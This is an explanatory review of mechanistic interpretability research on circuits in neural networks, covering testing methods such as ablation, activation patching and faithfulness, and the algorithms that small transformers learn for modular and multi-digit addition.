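# Circuits in neural networks that carry out addition, parsing and other step-by-step procedures

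## What a circuit is and how one is tested

A circuit is a part of a neural network that carries out one identifiable computation, such as adding two digits or tracking which noun a verb has to agree with. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's outputs by working out what its internal parts compute. This research is needed because a neural network learns its steps in training instead of having them written by a programmer. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs match a body of examples, so the finished network may add correctly without its makers knowing how.

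Arithmetic and grammar make good test cases because people already know procedures that give the right answers. A network that outputs 7 after "3+4=" could have stored that sum as a fact. It could also count up from 3, add in columns as schoolchildren do, or follow a procedure unfamiliar to people. All of these methods output 7, so to find out which one the network uses, researchers have to examine and alter the computation between input and output.

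### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current large language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single symbols, and predicts the next one. The prompt "3+4=" has four tokens, and a model that can add should predict "7" next.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the vocabulary that most later work uses. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each token position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it. An attention layer contains several attention heads, each of which moves information from one position to another, for instance from the "4" to the "=". An MLP (multilayer perceptron)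 layer works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that number. After the last layer, the unembedding converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The model gives tokens with higher logits a higher probability of coming next.

Information in these models flows only forwards through the text, so the "=" position can receive information from the "3" and the "4", but the "3" position can't receive any from the "4". *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four open language models and found that a few heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers raise the logit of the right answer.

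### Circuits as subgraphs

Because every part adds its output to the stream, one can draw a transformer as a graph. The nodes are the token embeddings, the heads, the MLP layers and the final logits, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that can read its output. A toy model with one head followed by one MLP layer has four nodes and six edges. The embeddings feed the head, the MLP layer and the logits; the head feeds the MLP layer and the logits; and the MLP layer feeds the logits. A circuit is a subgraph, meaning some of these nodes and edges. For "3+4=" it might be the single chain from embeddings to head to MLP layer to logits, with the head fetching the numbers and the MLP layer turning them into a 7. Real models are far larger: in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019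 that researchers still use heavily because it is small.

Researchers agree that a circuit is a subgraph but disagree about which subgraphs count as circuits. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image-recognition network called InceptionV1 and defined a circuit as a set of features and the weights that join them. A feature here is a neuron, or a combination of neurons in one layer, that responds to some describable property of the image. One of their examples is a car detector whose incoming weights make it respond more strongly to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The weights themselves are the evidence for a circuit, and the test is to edit them, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will change. The definition does not require a circuit to reproduce any behaviour of the whole network.

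Work on language models usually starts instead with a behaviour, such as completing sums. A circuit is then a subgraph that preserves the behaviour while the rest of the network is disabled. The whole network also meets this condition, so Hanna and colleagues define a circuit as the *minimal* subgraph that preserves the behaviour. Strict minimality is close to impossible to verify, because the number of possible subsets doubles with every added edge, and the toy example's six edges already allow 64. In practice, researchers accept a small subgraph that may not be the smallest. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that contained 1–2% of the model's edges and kept at least 85% of its performance.

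Researchers can also require the subgraph to work alone. When they disable the rest of a network, they usually replace its activations with uninformative ones, which still give the circuit a normal background to work against. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that most circuits fail once everything outside them contributes zero. A circuit in the ordinary sense may therefore owe part of its success to the supposedly disabled parts of the network. They use the word "sheaf" for a subgraph that takes part in the computation and can also perform the task in isolation.

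### Where, what, and two meanings of "modular"

An explanation needs both a subgraph and the algorithm it follows, which Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call the "where" and the "what" in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Two researchers could agree that a certain head and a certain MLP layer produce the 7, but disagree about whether the layer looks up 3+4 in something like a table or combines rough cues about the size and last digit of the answer. To connect the two parts, Méloux and colleagues require a mapping from activations to the algorithm's variables, so that a given pattern of activity stands for "the second number is 4". Running the network a few steps and then translating its activations must give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm.

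Some researchers find a subgraph that reproduces the behaviour and then try to interpret it. Others start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for activations that behave like its variables.

The word "modular" can be confusing in this field because it has two unrelated meanings. Modular addition keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, as on a twelve-hour clock, where five hours after nine is two. A modular design is made of parts that each do one sub-task and can be shared by several larger computations. A network can perform modular addition without having a modular design, and vice versa.

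### Reading a quantity with a probe

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to read a quantity from a network's activations. For example, they might record the residual stream at the "=" for many sums and train a probe to output each total. If the probe then gives 7 for "3+4=" and 9 for "3+6=", and neither sum was in its training data, the stream contains information about the total.

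However, the network may not use the information that a probe finds. Addition poses a further problem, because a linear probe takes weighted sums and can therefore do the addition itself. If the stream at the "=" contains the 3 and the 4 separately, each as a position along some direction, the probe can succeed before the network has added them. Its success would not show whether the network adds at that point. This is one reason why researchers usually combine probes with other evidence. Nikankin and colleagues trained a probe for every layer and position of Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, and could read the right answer with high accuracy only at the last position and only from about halfway through the network. They combined this with experiments that changed the activations.

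### Removing a component

Ablation removes a component's contribution so that researchers can see what stops working. It is commonly done in three ways, each suited to a slightly different question. For example, a model running on "3+4=" might have a head that copies the second number to the "=" position.

- Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. Later layers may never have met a zero there during training, so the model can break for reasons that have nothing to do with the missing 4.
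- Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over many sums. The later layers receive something like "some number or other", and the model should lose its preference for 7.
- Swapped-in ablation substitutes the head's output on another prompt. With "3+6=" as the other prompt, the later layers receive a 6, and the model should output 9.

Hanna and colleagues use swapped-in values and cite earlier advice to avoid the other two methods because both can push a model outside its normal range. They add that mean ablation seems a reasonable substitute in practice. But if every prompt in the average is an addition, a component that registers "this is an addition" has nearly the same output on all of them. Replacing that output with its mean changes almost nothing, so the component appears unimportant even if the model depends on it heavily.

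### Swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching tests one component at a time by replacing its activation with one from another run and measuring how the output changes. For example, a researcher runs the model on "3+6=" and stores its activations, then runs it on "3+4=" with one component's activation replaced by the stored one. If the output changes from 7 to 9, the difference between the two prompts passes through that component. If the probability of 7 only falls, the component matters but does not carry the whole difference.

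Nikankin and colleagues turn this into a number by averaging two relative changes, the rise in the probability of the other prompt's answer and the fall in the probability of the original one:

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(9)-P(9)}{P(9)} + \frac{P(7)-P^*(7)}{P^*(7)}\right]$$

Here $P$ is the probability before the patch and $P^*$ the probability after it. If a patch raises the probability of 9 from 0.02 to 0.20 and lowers the probability of 7 from 0.90 to 0.60, the first term is 9, the second is 0.5, and $E$ is 4.75. Almost all of $E$ comes from the answer that was very improbable before the patch, so the measure can be quite sensitive to tiny starting probabilities.

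The choice of prompts also limits what patching can find. "3+4=" and "3+6=" share their first two tokens, and since activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position, the activations at those two positions are identical in both runs. Patching them has no effect, even though any model needs the 3 to get the sum right. Finding the components that handle the first number or the plus sign requires pairs of prompts that differ at those positions. Nikankin and colleagues drew the second prompt at random, for example pairing "226–68=" with "21+17=".

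Path patching restricts the swap to one route. In the toy model, the head feeds both the MLP layer and the logits, so ordinary patching of the head changes what both receive. With path patching, the MLP layer receives the head's output from "3+6=" while the logits still receive its output from "3+4=". If that alone moves the answer to 9, and the same swap on the direct edge from head to logits has no effect, then the head's contribution to the answer runs through the MLP layer. Researchers use path patching to turn a list of important components into a graph.

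Testing every edge this way takes a separate run for each, which quickly adds up to a lot of compute. A popular shortcut, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of each swap by multiplying the change in activation by the slope of the model's error at that point. It scores every edge using two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate is wrong where the slope is flat but a larger change in activation would affect the error. Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the slope at several steps between the two prompts. They also found that a circuit identified by a shortcut can have nearly the same components as a known circuit and still be less faithful, so resemblance to a known circuit is weak evidence that a new one is right.

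### Faithfulness

Faithfulness measures how much of the full network's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is gone. Let $s$ be some score for how well the model does the task, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit, i.e. the model with every component ablated. Then

$$F(C) = \frac{s(C) - s(\varnothing)}{s(M) - s(\varnothing)}$$

If the circuit scores 0.97, the empty circuit 0.20 and the full model 1.00, faithfulness is (0.97 − 0.20) / (1.00 − 0.20), or 0.96. (Nikankin and colleagues report the same average faithfulness for their circuits across the four arithmetic operations.) Subtracting the empty circuit's score corrects for what a fully ablated model can still score, for instance by favouring common numbers. If the empty circuit had scored 0.90, the same 0.97 would give a faithfulness of only 0.70.

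Nikankin and colleagues calculate faithfulness by dividing the logit of the right answer by the highest logit of any token, so a score of 0.97 on a single prompt means that some other token has a higher logit than the 7. They treat the score as a proxy for accuracy, but a faithfulness of 0.96 does not mean that the circuit gets 96% of sums right. The score also depends on the kind of ablation. Hanna and colleagues replace everything outside the circuit with activations from the other prompt, so their "empty circuit" is the full model running on "3+6=" and answering 9. A circuit can also score above 1 by leaving out components that work against the right answer. Such a circuit outperforms the full model but describes it less accurately.

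### Sufficiency and necessity

A high faithfulness score is evidence that a circuit is sufficient, meaning that it can produce the behaviour given whatever replaces the rest of the network. A circuit is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, which researchers test by ablating the circuit and leaving everything else intact. Suppose a model is adding 3 + 4, and two heads both copy the 4 to the "=" position. If the model still answers 7 when either head is removed alone, neither head is necessary, although a circuit with just one of them is sufficient. If only one head copies the 3, that head is necessary but not sufficient by itself.

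Chen and colleagues recount earlier findings of backup heads that stay nearly inactive in normal runs and take over when researchers ablate the main ones. An experimenter who ablated only the main head would see little change and might wrongly conclude that it had been doing nothing.

A circuit is complete if it contains everything in the network that contributes to the behaviour, and minimal if it contains nothing else. Chen and colleagues test completeness by running the rest of the network without the circuit. If the circuit is complete, the rest should no longer favour 7 when given "3+4=". A more demanding test removes the same head from both the circuit and the full network and compares the effects. If the circuit fails but the full network still outputs 7, the network has a backup that the circuit lacks.

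A circuit is minimal if every part of it is necessary. One test is to remove the parts one at a time and check whether faithfulness drops each time. If two heads are interchangeable, however, this test would exclude one of them, even though a complete circuit must include both. A fairer test is to remove one of the pair first and then check whether removing the other lowers faithfulness. Even circuits that do well on sufficiency and completeness need not be unique, since Méloux and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found several different circuits for the same behaviour.

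### Testing the algorithm

Interchange intervention accuracy tests which algorithm a network carries out, whereas the tests from ablation to minimality concern where the computation happens. The researcher writes down a candidate algorithm, for instance "take the first number, take the second number, add them, output the total", and proposes that certain activations in the network hold one of its variables. The researcher then swaps those activations between two runs, as in patching, and checks whether the network's output is exactly what the algorithm predicts. The accuracy is the share of swaps for which the prediction is correct.

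The choice of prompts also matters. Suppose some activations in the run on "3+4=" might hold either the second number or the total. Replacing them with their values from "3+6=" should change the answer to 9 in both cases. A prompt with a different first number can distinguish these possibilities. With values from "2+6=", the answer should become 9 if the activations hold the second number (3+6) and 8 if they hold the total (2+6).

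A score of 1 means that every swap gave the result the algorithm predicted, although researchers can try only a sample of swaps in all but very small networks. Researchers must also propose an algorithm before they can test it. Méloux and colleagues note that no systematic method exists for choosing candidates, so a high score shows that one algorithm fits but doesn't rule out that an untested one would fit equally well.

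### Neurons or learned features

Each of these tests needs a list of components to remove or swap, and researchers disagree about what those components should be below the level of heads and layers. Neurons are the obvious choice because the network already contains them, but Olah and colleagues found that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They explained this by superposition, in which the network spreads a feature over many neurons so that it can fit in more features than it has neurons. Much of the field then turned to learned features. A second network, typically a sparse autoencoder, extracts these by re-describing each set of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The drawback is that the resulting circuit describes an approximation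 of the original network.

In 2026 several groups went back to using neurons as the units of circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features from sparse autoencoders, and built a method for tracing circuits through them. In October Cammarata went further, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the classic examples of superposition, including those in the 2020 essay Cammarata co-wrote, were misreadings. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as a single job. Chris Potts of Stanford University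 considers the hypothesis little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in their study fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, but it adds the token "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for circuit tracing, because later components can only use what a neuron adds.

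Readable neurons could still be too numerous to follow. In another Goodfire study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one language model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%, though they grant that some neurons are polysemantic. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same 2.9% allowance to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is too many for anyone to read in a diagram. These counts cover everything a model does with a token, and a single task can need far fewer neurons. Nikankin and colleagues got high faithfulness on arithmetic with about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late MLP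 layers.

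## Addition modulo a prime in small networks

Researchers understand the circuit for addition modulo a prime better than any other. In this kind of addition, sums wrap around at the prime, as hours do at 12 on a clock. The task is small enough to test a network on every possible input, but a network can't solve it with weighted sums alone. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 60 + 70 gives 17, and then worked out how it does this (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023).

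### A late jump in accuracy

The model reads three tokens, the two numbers and an "=", and gives its answer at the "=". It has four attention heads and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained the model on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. They also used weight decay, which shrinks the weights throughout training, so only those that reduce the error enough stay large.

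The model soon answered every training sum correctly but did badly on unseen ones, which suggests that it had memorised its examples. Its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Power and colleagues first reported this kind of delayed jump in 2022 and called it grokking. Memorised sums are little help with new ones, so the model must have learned a general method.

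### Adding by turning angles

The method treats each number $a$ as the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and $p$ is the modulus. The whole number $k$ is the frequency, the number of times the angle goes round the circle as $a$ runs from 0 to $p$. The embedding stores the cosine and sine of this angle, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. These are Fourier features, directions in activation space whose values follow the sine or cosine of a number with a fixed period. Adding two numbers means turning through one angle and then the other. Subtracting $p$ changes the angle by $k$ full turns, which leaves the point in the same place, so taking the remainder needs no extra step.

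The network holds cosines and sines rather than the angles themselves, so it has to combine them using two standard identities:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Both contain products of a feature of $a$ with a feature of $b$, and these products are the part that weighted sums can't supply. A third identity then gives a score for each candidate answer $c$:

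$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

For each $c$, $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants that the output weights can store, so this last step is only a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

For 3 + 4 modulo 5 with $k = 1$, each step of 1 is a turn of 72°, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. The first two identities give a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59, which are the coordinates of the point at 144°, the position of 2. The answer 2 scores cos 0° = 1, the answers 1 and 3 score cos 72° = 0.31, and the answers 0 and 4 score cos 144° = −0.81.

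### Why 113 needs several frequencies

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are about 3.2° apart. At the lowest frequency, the right answer still scores 1, but the answers on either side of it score about 0.9985. A network could widen this gap by multiplying all its scores by a huge factor, but weight decay penalizes the large weights this would require.

Using a higher frequency doesn't by itself widen the gap between the right answer and the closest wrong ones. Because 113 is prime, every frequency places the numbers on the same 113 points in a different order, so some wrong answer always scores only 0.0015 below the right one. Which wrong answers come this close depends on the frequency. At $k = 14$, they are the numbers 8 away from the right answer, since 8 × 14 = 112 is one short of 113. At $k = 35$, those numbers land almost opposite the right answer and score −0.990, so adding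 the two scores puts them far below it. Numbers 16 away score high at both frequencies, with 0.994 and 0.961, but only −0.65 at $k = 52$.

Nanda and colleagues' main model uses the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is 16 away from it, would score about 2.6.

### Evidence from weights, activations and ablation

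Only six of the 56 possible frequencies have a sizeable presence in the embedding, and later parts of the model use five of those. The weights that connect the MLP neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the size of the whole.

The model has combined the two numbers by the MLP layer. Nanda and colleagues read that layer's activations along the ten directions that the output weights use and found the cosine or sine of the summed angle in each, which explained 93–98% of the variance. They trace some of the multiplication to the attention layer, where each head multiplies its attention weight by the content it copies. In two of the four heads, both factors are waves of the same frequency. The other two mostly make the embeddings larger.

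Ablation tests whether the model depends on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits considerably raised the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the other components were slightly harmful. In a separate test, deleting the ten directions from the MLP activations raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing at random among the 113 answers. Four more models with different random starting weights gave similar results, although each used its own set of three or four frequencies.

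This is unusually strong evidence for a circuit, since the weights, the activations and the ablations all support the same formula. However, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out, Nanda and colleagues showed that the MLP layer outputs the right waves but not how its neurons produce them. Each neuron applies ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and it isn't obvious how that yields a trigonometric identity.

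### What happens before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final circuit, they looked for it in earlier versions of the model. They measured how well each version did with only the five frequencies, and how much worse it did on its training sums without them. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the model memorised the training sums and the five frequencies played no part. From then until about pass 9,400, the circuit grew steadily, but accuracy on new sums stayed poor because the memorised answers still interfered. Weight decay then removed those answers, which made accuracy jump well after the circuit had formed.

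Weight decay matters because the general circuit fits the data with smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks did not grok. With enough training data, performance on training and test sums improved together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a similar explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient general one. Their account correctly predicted "ungrokking", where a network that has grokked goes back to memorising when training continues on too few examples.

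He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found slightly different timing in a network without attention that adds modulo 23. Its weights kept growing while test performance improved, and weight decay became dominant only later. While memorising, the network first learned sums whose reversed form was also in the training set, such as 3 + 4 and 4 + 3, and its accuracy on the remaining training sums fell to zero before recovering. In both networks, a general solution emerges as weight decay prunes the rest, but the exact boundaries between phases probably depend on the set-up. These findings don't let researchers forecast a jump in test performance, because the measures that Nanda and colleagues used require knowing the finished circuit.

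### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the procedure above the Clock and asked whether similar networks always learn it. They compared a standard one-layer transformer with one that had constant attention, which gives every position the same weight whatever the numbers are. Constant attention can't multiply features of the two numbers together, but the second network still learned to add modulo 59 perfectly, using a method they called the Pizza.

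Both methods start by placing the two numbers on a circle. The Clock then adds the angles, which gives another point on the rim. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which usually lies inside the circle:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{point } a + \text{point } b) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer, a bit like finding which slice of a pizza a topping is on. The midpoint's direction gives only half the summed angle, and the network has to double it. It can do this with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. The final step compares the result with each candidate answer, as in the Clock, but the score has an extra factor:

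$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The factor shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. Two sums with the same answer modulo 5 show the effect at $k = 1$:

| Sum | Method | Score for 2 (right) | Score for 1 and 3 | Score for 0 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 | Clock | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| 3 + 4 | Pizza | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.65 |
| 0 + 2 | Clock | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
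| 0 + 2 | Pizza | 0.31 | 0.10 | −0.25 |

If the two numbers are exactly opposite, like 1 and 7 on a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint is the centre of the circle and the network can't recover the answer from it. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. Several circles with different frequencies make up for this, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut the Pizza network down to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, the Pizza network got 91.4% right and the Clock network got 100%.

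He and colleagues explain how ReLU neurons can produce such scores in their network, which also adds the two embeddings before any neuron acts on them. Each neuron responds to a single frequency and contributes the right wave plus some unwanted ones. The unwanted waves differ from neuron to neuron and largely cancel when there are many neurons, but smaller false peaks remain at $2a$ and $2b$. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, these fall on 1 and 3. He and colleagues also replaced ReLU in the trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4%, roughly the level of guessing, with a linear function or a cube. This fits the Pizza's reliance on something like an absolute value. Their explanation only partly fills the gap in Nanda and colleagues' account, because Nanda and colleagues' transformer also has attention.

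### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to distinguish the methods. Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the first number's embedding affects an output score in the same way as a small change to the second's. In the Pizza it mostly does, because the network begins by averaging the two embeddings. In the Clock, the network multiplies features of the two embeddings, so the effect of changing one number depends on the other. Gradient symmetricity was 99% for the constant-attention network and 33% for the standard one.

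Distance irrelevance measures how little the right answer's logit depends on the gap between the two numbers being added. It is near 0 if the gap alone determines the logit and near 1 if the gap makes no difference. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85, as the extra factor in the Pizza formula predicts. On single circles of the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in all the logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

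Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with attention partway between constant and standard. Mostly constant attention led to the Pizza and mostly standard attention to the Clock, with a fairly sharp change in between. Wider networks needed attention closer to standard to learn the Clock. But these results cover only networks whose embeddings formed circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of the deeper ones. The others arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, and the paper left most of them unexplained.

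### The approximate Chinese Remainder account

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number's remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13 determine its value modulo 91, because 91 = 7 × 13 and the two factors share no divisor greater than 1. For example, the numbers from 0 to 90 with remainder 3 modulo 7 are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, those with remainder 10 modulo 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

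A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors, but waves can do something similar. The wave at $k = 14$ gives high scores to numbers that differ from the right answer by small multiples of 8. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset (an exact coset would be, for example, all the numbers that leave remainder 3 modulo 7). The wave at $k = 35$ gives high scores to a different set, and the right answer is in both sets. Adding waves until one answer stands out is a soft version of comparing the two lists.

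McCracken and colleagues studied transformers and plain MLP networks with one to four layers. In both Clock and Pizza networks, the input to nearly every first-layer neuron was close to the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ with the same frequency. In many of the networks, they could replace neurons with fitted waves and keep 100% accuracy, though deeper transformer layers also needed waves in $a + b$. They also proved that the number of frequencies a network needs to separate the correct answer from the wrong ones by a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that four random frequencies of equal weight have at least a 50% chance of putting the correct answer more than 0.4 ahead of every wrong one. The number of frequencies in trained networks grew as predicted over a wide range of moduli. One exception was MLP networks with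 a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which used every available frequency for reasons the researchers don't know.

The growth in frequencies is good evidence for a common strategy. The link to the Chinese Remainder Theorem seems looser to me than the name suggests, because by their own account any neuron that computes a wave satisfies their definition of an approximate coset. Their results for 66, which isn't prime, are also mixed. Networks were more likely to learn frequencies that divide 66, but they often learned only one of these alongside others that don't, and neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved similarly.

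Periodic solutions appear in many kinds of network. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found them in two MLP networks and a transformer that add modulo 97, with one training run each, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found them in an image generator that adds numbers shown in pictures. Li (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, found noisier versions in transformers whose weights could take only two or three values. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, found a single periodic circuit that handles sums of both numbers and variables. Large language models also have periodic features for numbers.

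### When two networks run the same algorithm

Some of the same researchers later questioned whether trained networks use the Clock at all. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the models that Zhong and colleagues had released. If the standard transformer used a pure Clock, the inputs to its MLP neurons should form a circle, but they formed a filled disc of midpoints, almost identical to the Pizza network's. The researchers conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

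They also recalculated the two measurements on hundreds of networks and found that neither always separates standard from constant attention. The scores overlapped, but the two groups still differed clearly in gradient symmetricity, and a few neurons in the standard transformers responded directly to the sum, as the Clock requires. I think standard attention adds a weak form of multiplication to a mostly Pizza-like computation.

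Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one algorithm or two depends on the level of description. At the coarsest level, every network that adds correctly modulo 59 does the same thing, including one that has memorised all 3,481 sums. One level down, the Clock and the Pizza both combine several periodic clues, while the memorising network doesn't. At the level of formulas, the Clock and the Pizza differ because only the Pizza's scores depend on the gap between the two numbers. At the level of weights, even two Clock networks differ if they use different frequencies. McCracken and colleagues make a similar point using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, how it does so and what physically carries it out. They suggest that earlier researchers disagreed partly because they compared networks at different levels.

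The right level of description depends on what one wants to predict. Predicting which sums will fail when a network loses all but one of its circles requires knowing whether it works like a Clock or a Pizza. The shared strategy is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network will use with a larger modulus. Predicting which frequencies it will use takes more detail than either the shared strategy or the Clock-Pizza distinction provides. He and colleagues trace the selection of frequencies to the random starting weights: several frequencies grow within each neuron during training, and the one that starts out largest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights becomes dominant.

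## Multi-digit addition in transformers trained only for arithmetic

The models described here write the answer to an addition problem with one token per digit, whereas a network that adds modulo 113 gives its answer in a single token. Carries make the digits of the answer depend on one another. Several groups have trained small transformers only on arithmetic to find out how a network handles carries.

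### Why the leading digit is the hardest

Schoolchildren add from right to left, so they know the carry into each column before they work on it. A language model that writes numbers in the usual order starts with the leftmost digit, so it has to work out every carry before it writes anything. For example, 555+444 is 999 but 555+445 is 1000, so changing the last digit of the question can change the first digit of the answer.

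How far a carry travels depends on the column sums. A column whose digits sum to 8 or less never passes on a carry, because an incoming carry raises the sum to 9 at most. A column that sums to 10 or more always passes one on. A column that sums to exactly 9 passes one on only if it receives one, so a run of these columns can relay a carry across the whole number, which is called a cascade. Only 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits sum to 9, so four given neighbouring columns all sum to 9 in about one random question in 10,000. Long cascades are therefore rare in random training data, and getting them wrong adds little to a model's average training loss.

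In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee and colleagues (2023) proved that any algorithm that writes the leading digit first needs every digit of both numbers from the start, while one that writes the units first needs only the two digits in the current column and the carry from the previous one. They trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters on three-digit sums in both orders. With answers in the usual order, it got about 87% of test sums right and improved little with more examples. With reversed answers, so that 128+367 gave 594, it learned the task from about 2,500 examples and got 99.97% right.

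In the reversed order, a model doesn't have to store the carry, because it can work it out from the digit it has just written. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) gives the example of a column whose digits sum to 9. If the model wrote 0, a carry came in and goes on to the next column, and if it wrote 9, there was no carry.

A transformer can meet the requirement that Lee and colleagues proved, because attention at the "=" can reach every digit. The difficulty is working through the whole cascade of carries in a fixed number of layers. Small models can do this. Papailiopoulos, one of Lee's co-authors, keeps a public leaderboard of the smallest transformers that can add ten-digit numbers. The smallest trained entry has 62 parameters and the smallest with hand-set weights has 10, and both are listed at 100% accuracy. However, contestants may choose the order of the digits, and writing the units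 first avoids much of the problem.

### A one-layer model that looks back two columns

In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads on five-digit sums such as "54321+77779=". The model writes the leading digit first, and answers are padded to six digits. It saw about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, so it can't have relied on memorised answers.

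The model's attention forms what the researchers call a double staircase. From the "=" onwards, each head attends to the two digits in one column, one from each number, and moves one column to the right with every new token. The heads are staggered, so together they cover three neighbouring columns at each step. When the model computes the thousands digit, the third head attends to the thousands column, the second to the hundreds and the first to the tens.

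Quirke and Barez propose that each head supplies a different piece of the answer:

- The third head supplies the sum of its own column, ignoring carries and keeping only the last digit, which gives ten possible values.
- The second head supplies one of three values for the next column to the right, depending on whether it makes a carry, sums to 9 or does neither.
- The first head supplies one of two values, depending on whether the column after that makes a carry.

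Together these give 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and the MLP layer would only have to store the right digit for each. Quirke and Barez say they have not proved by experiment that the layer does this.

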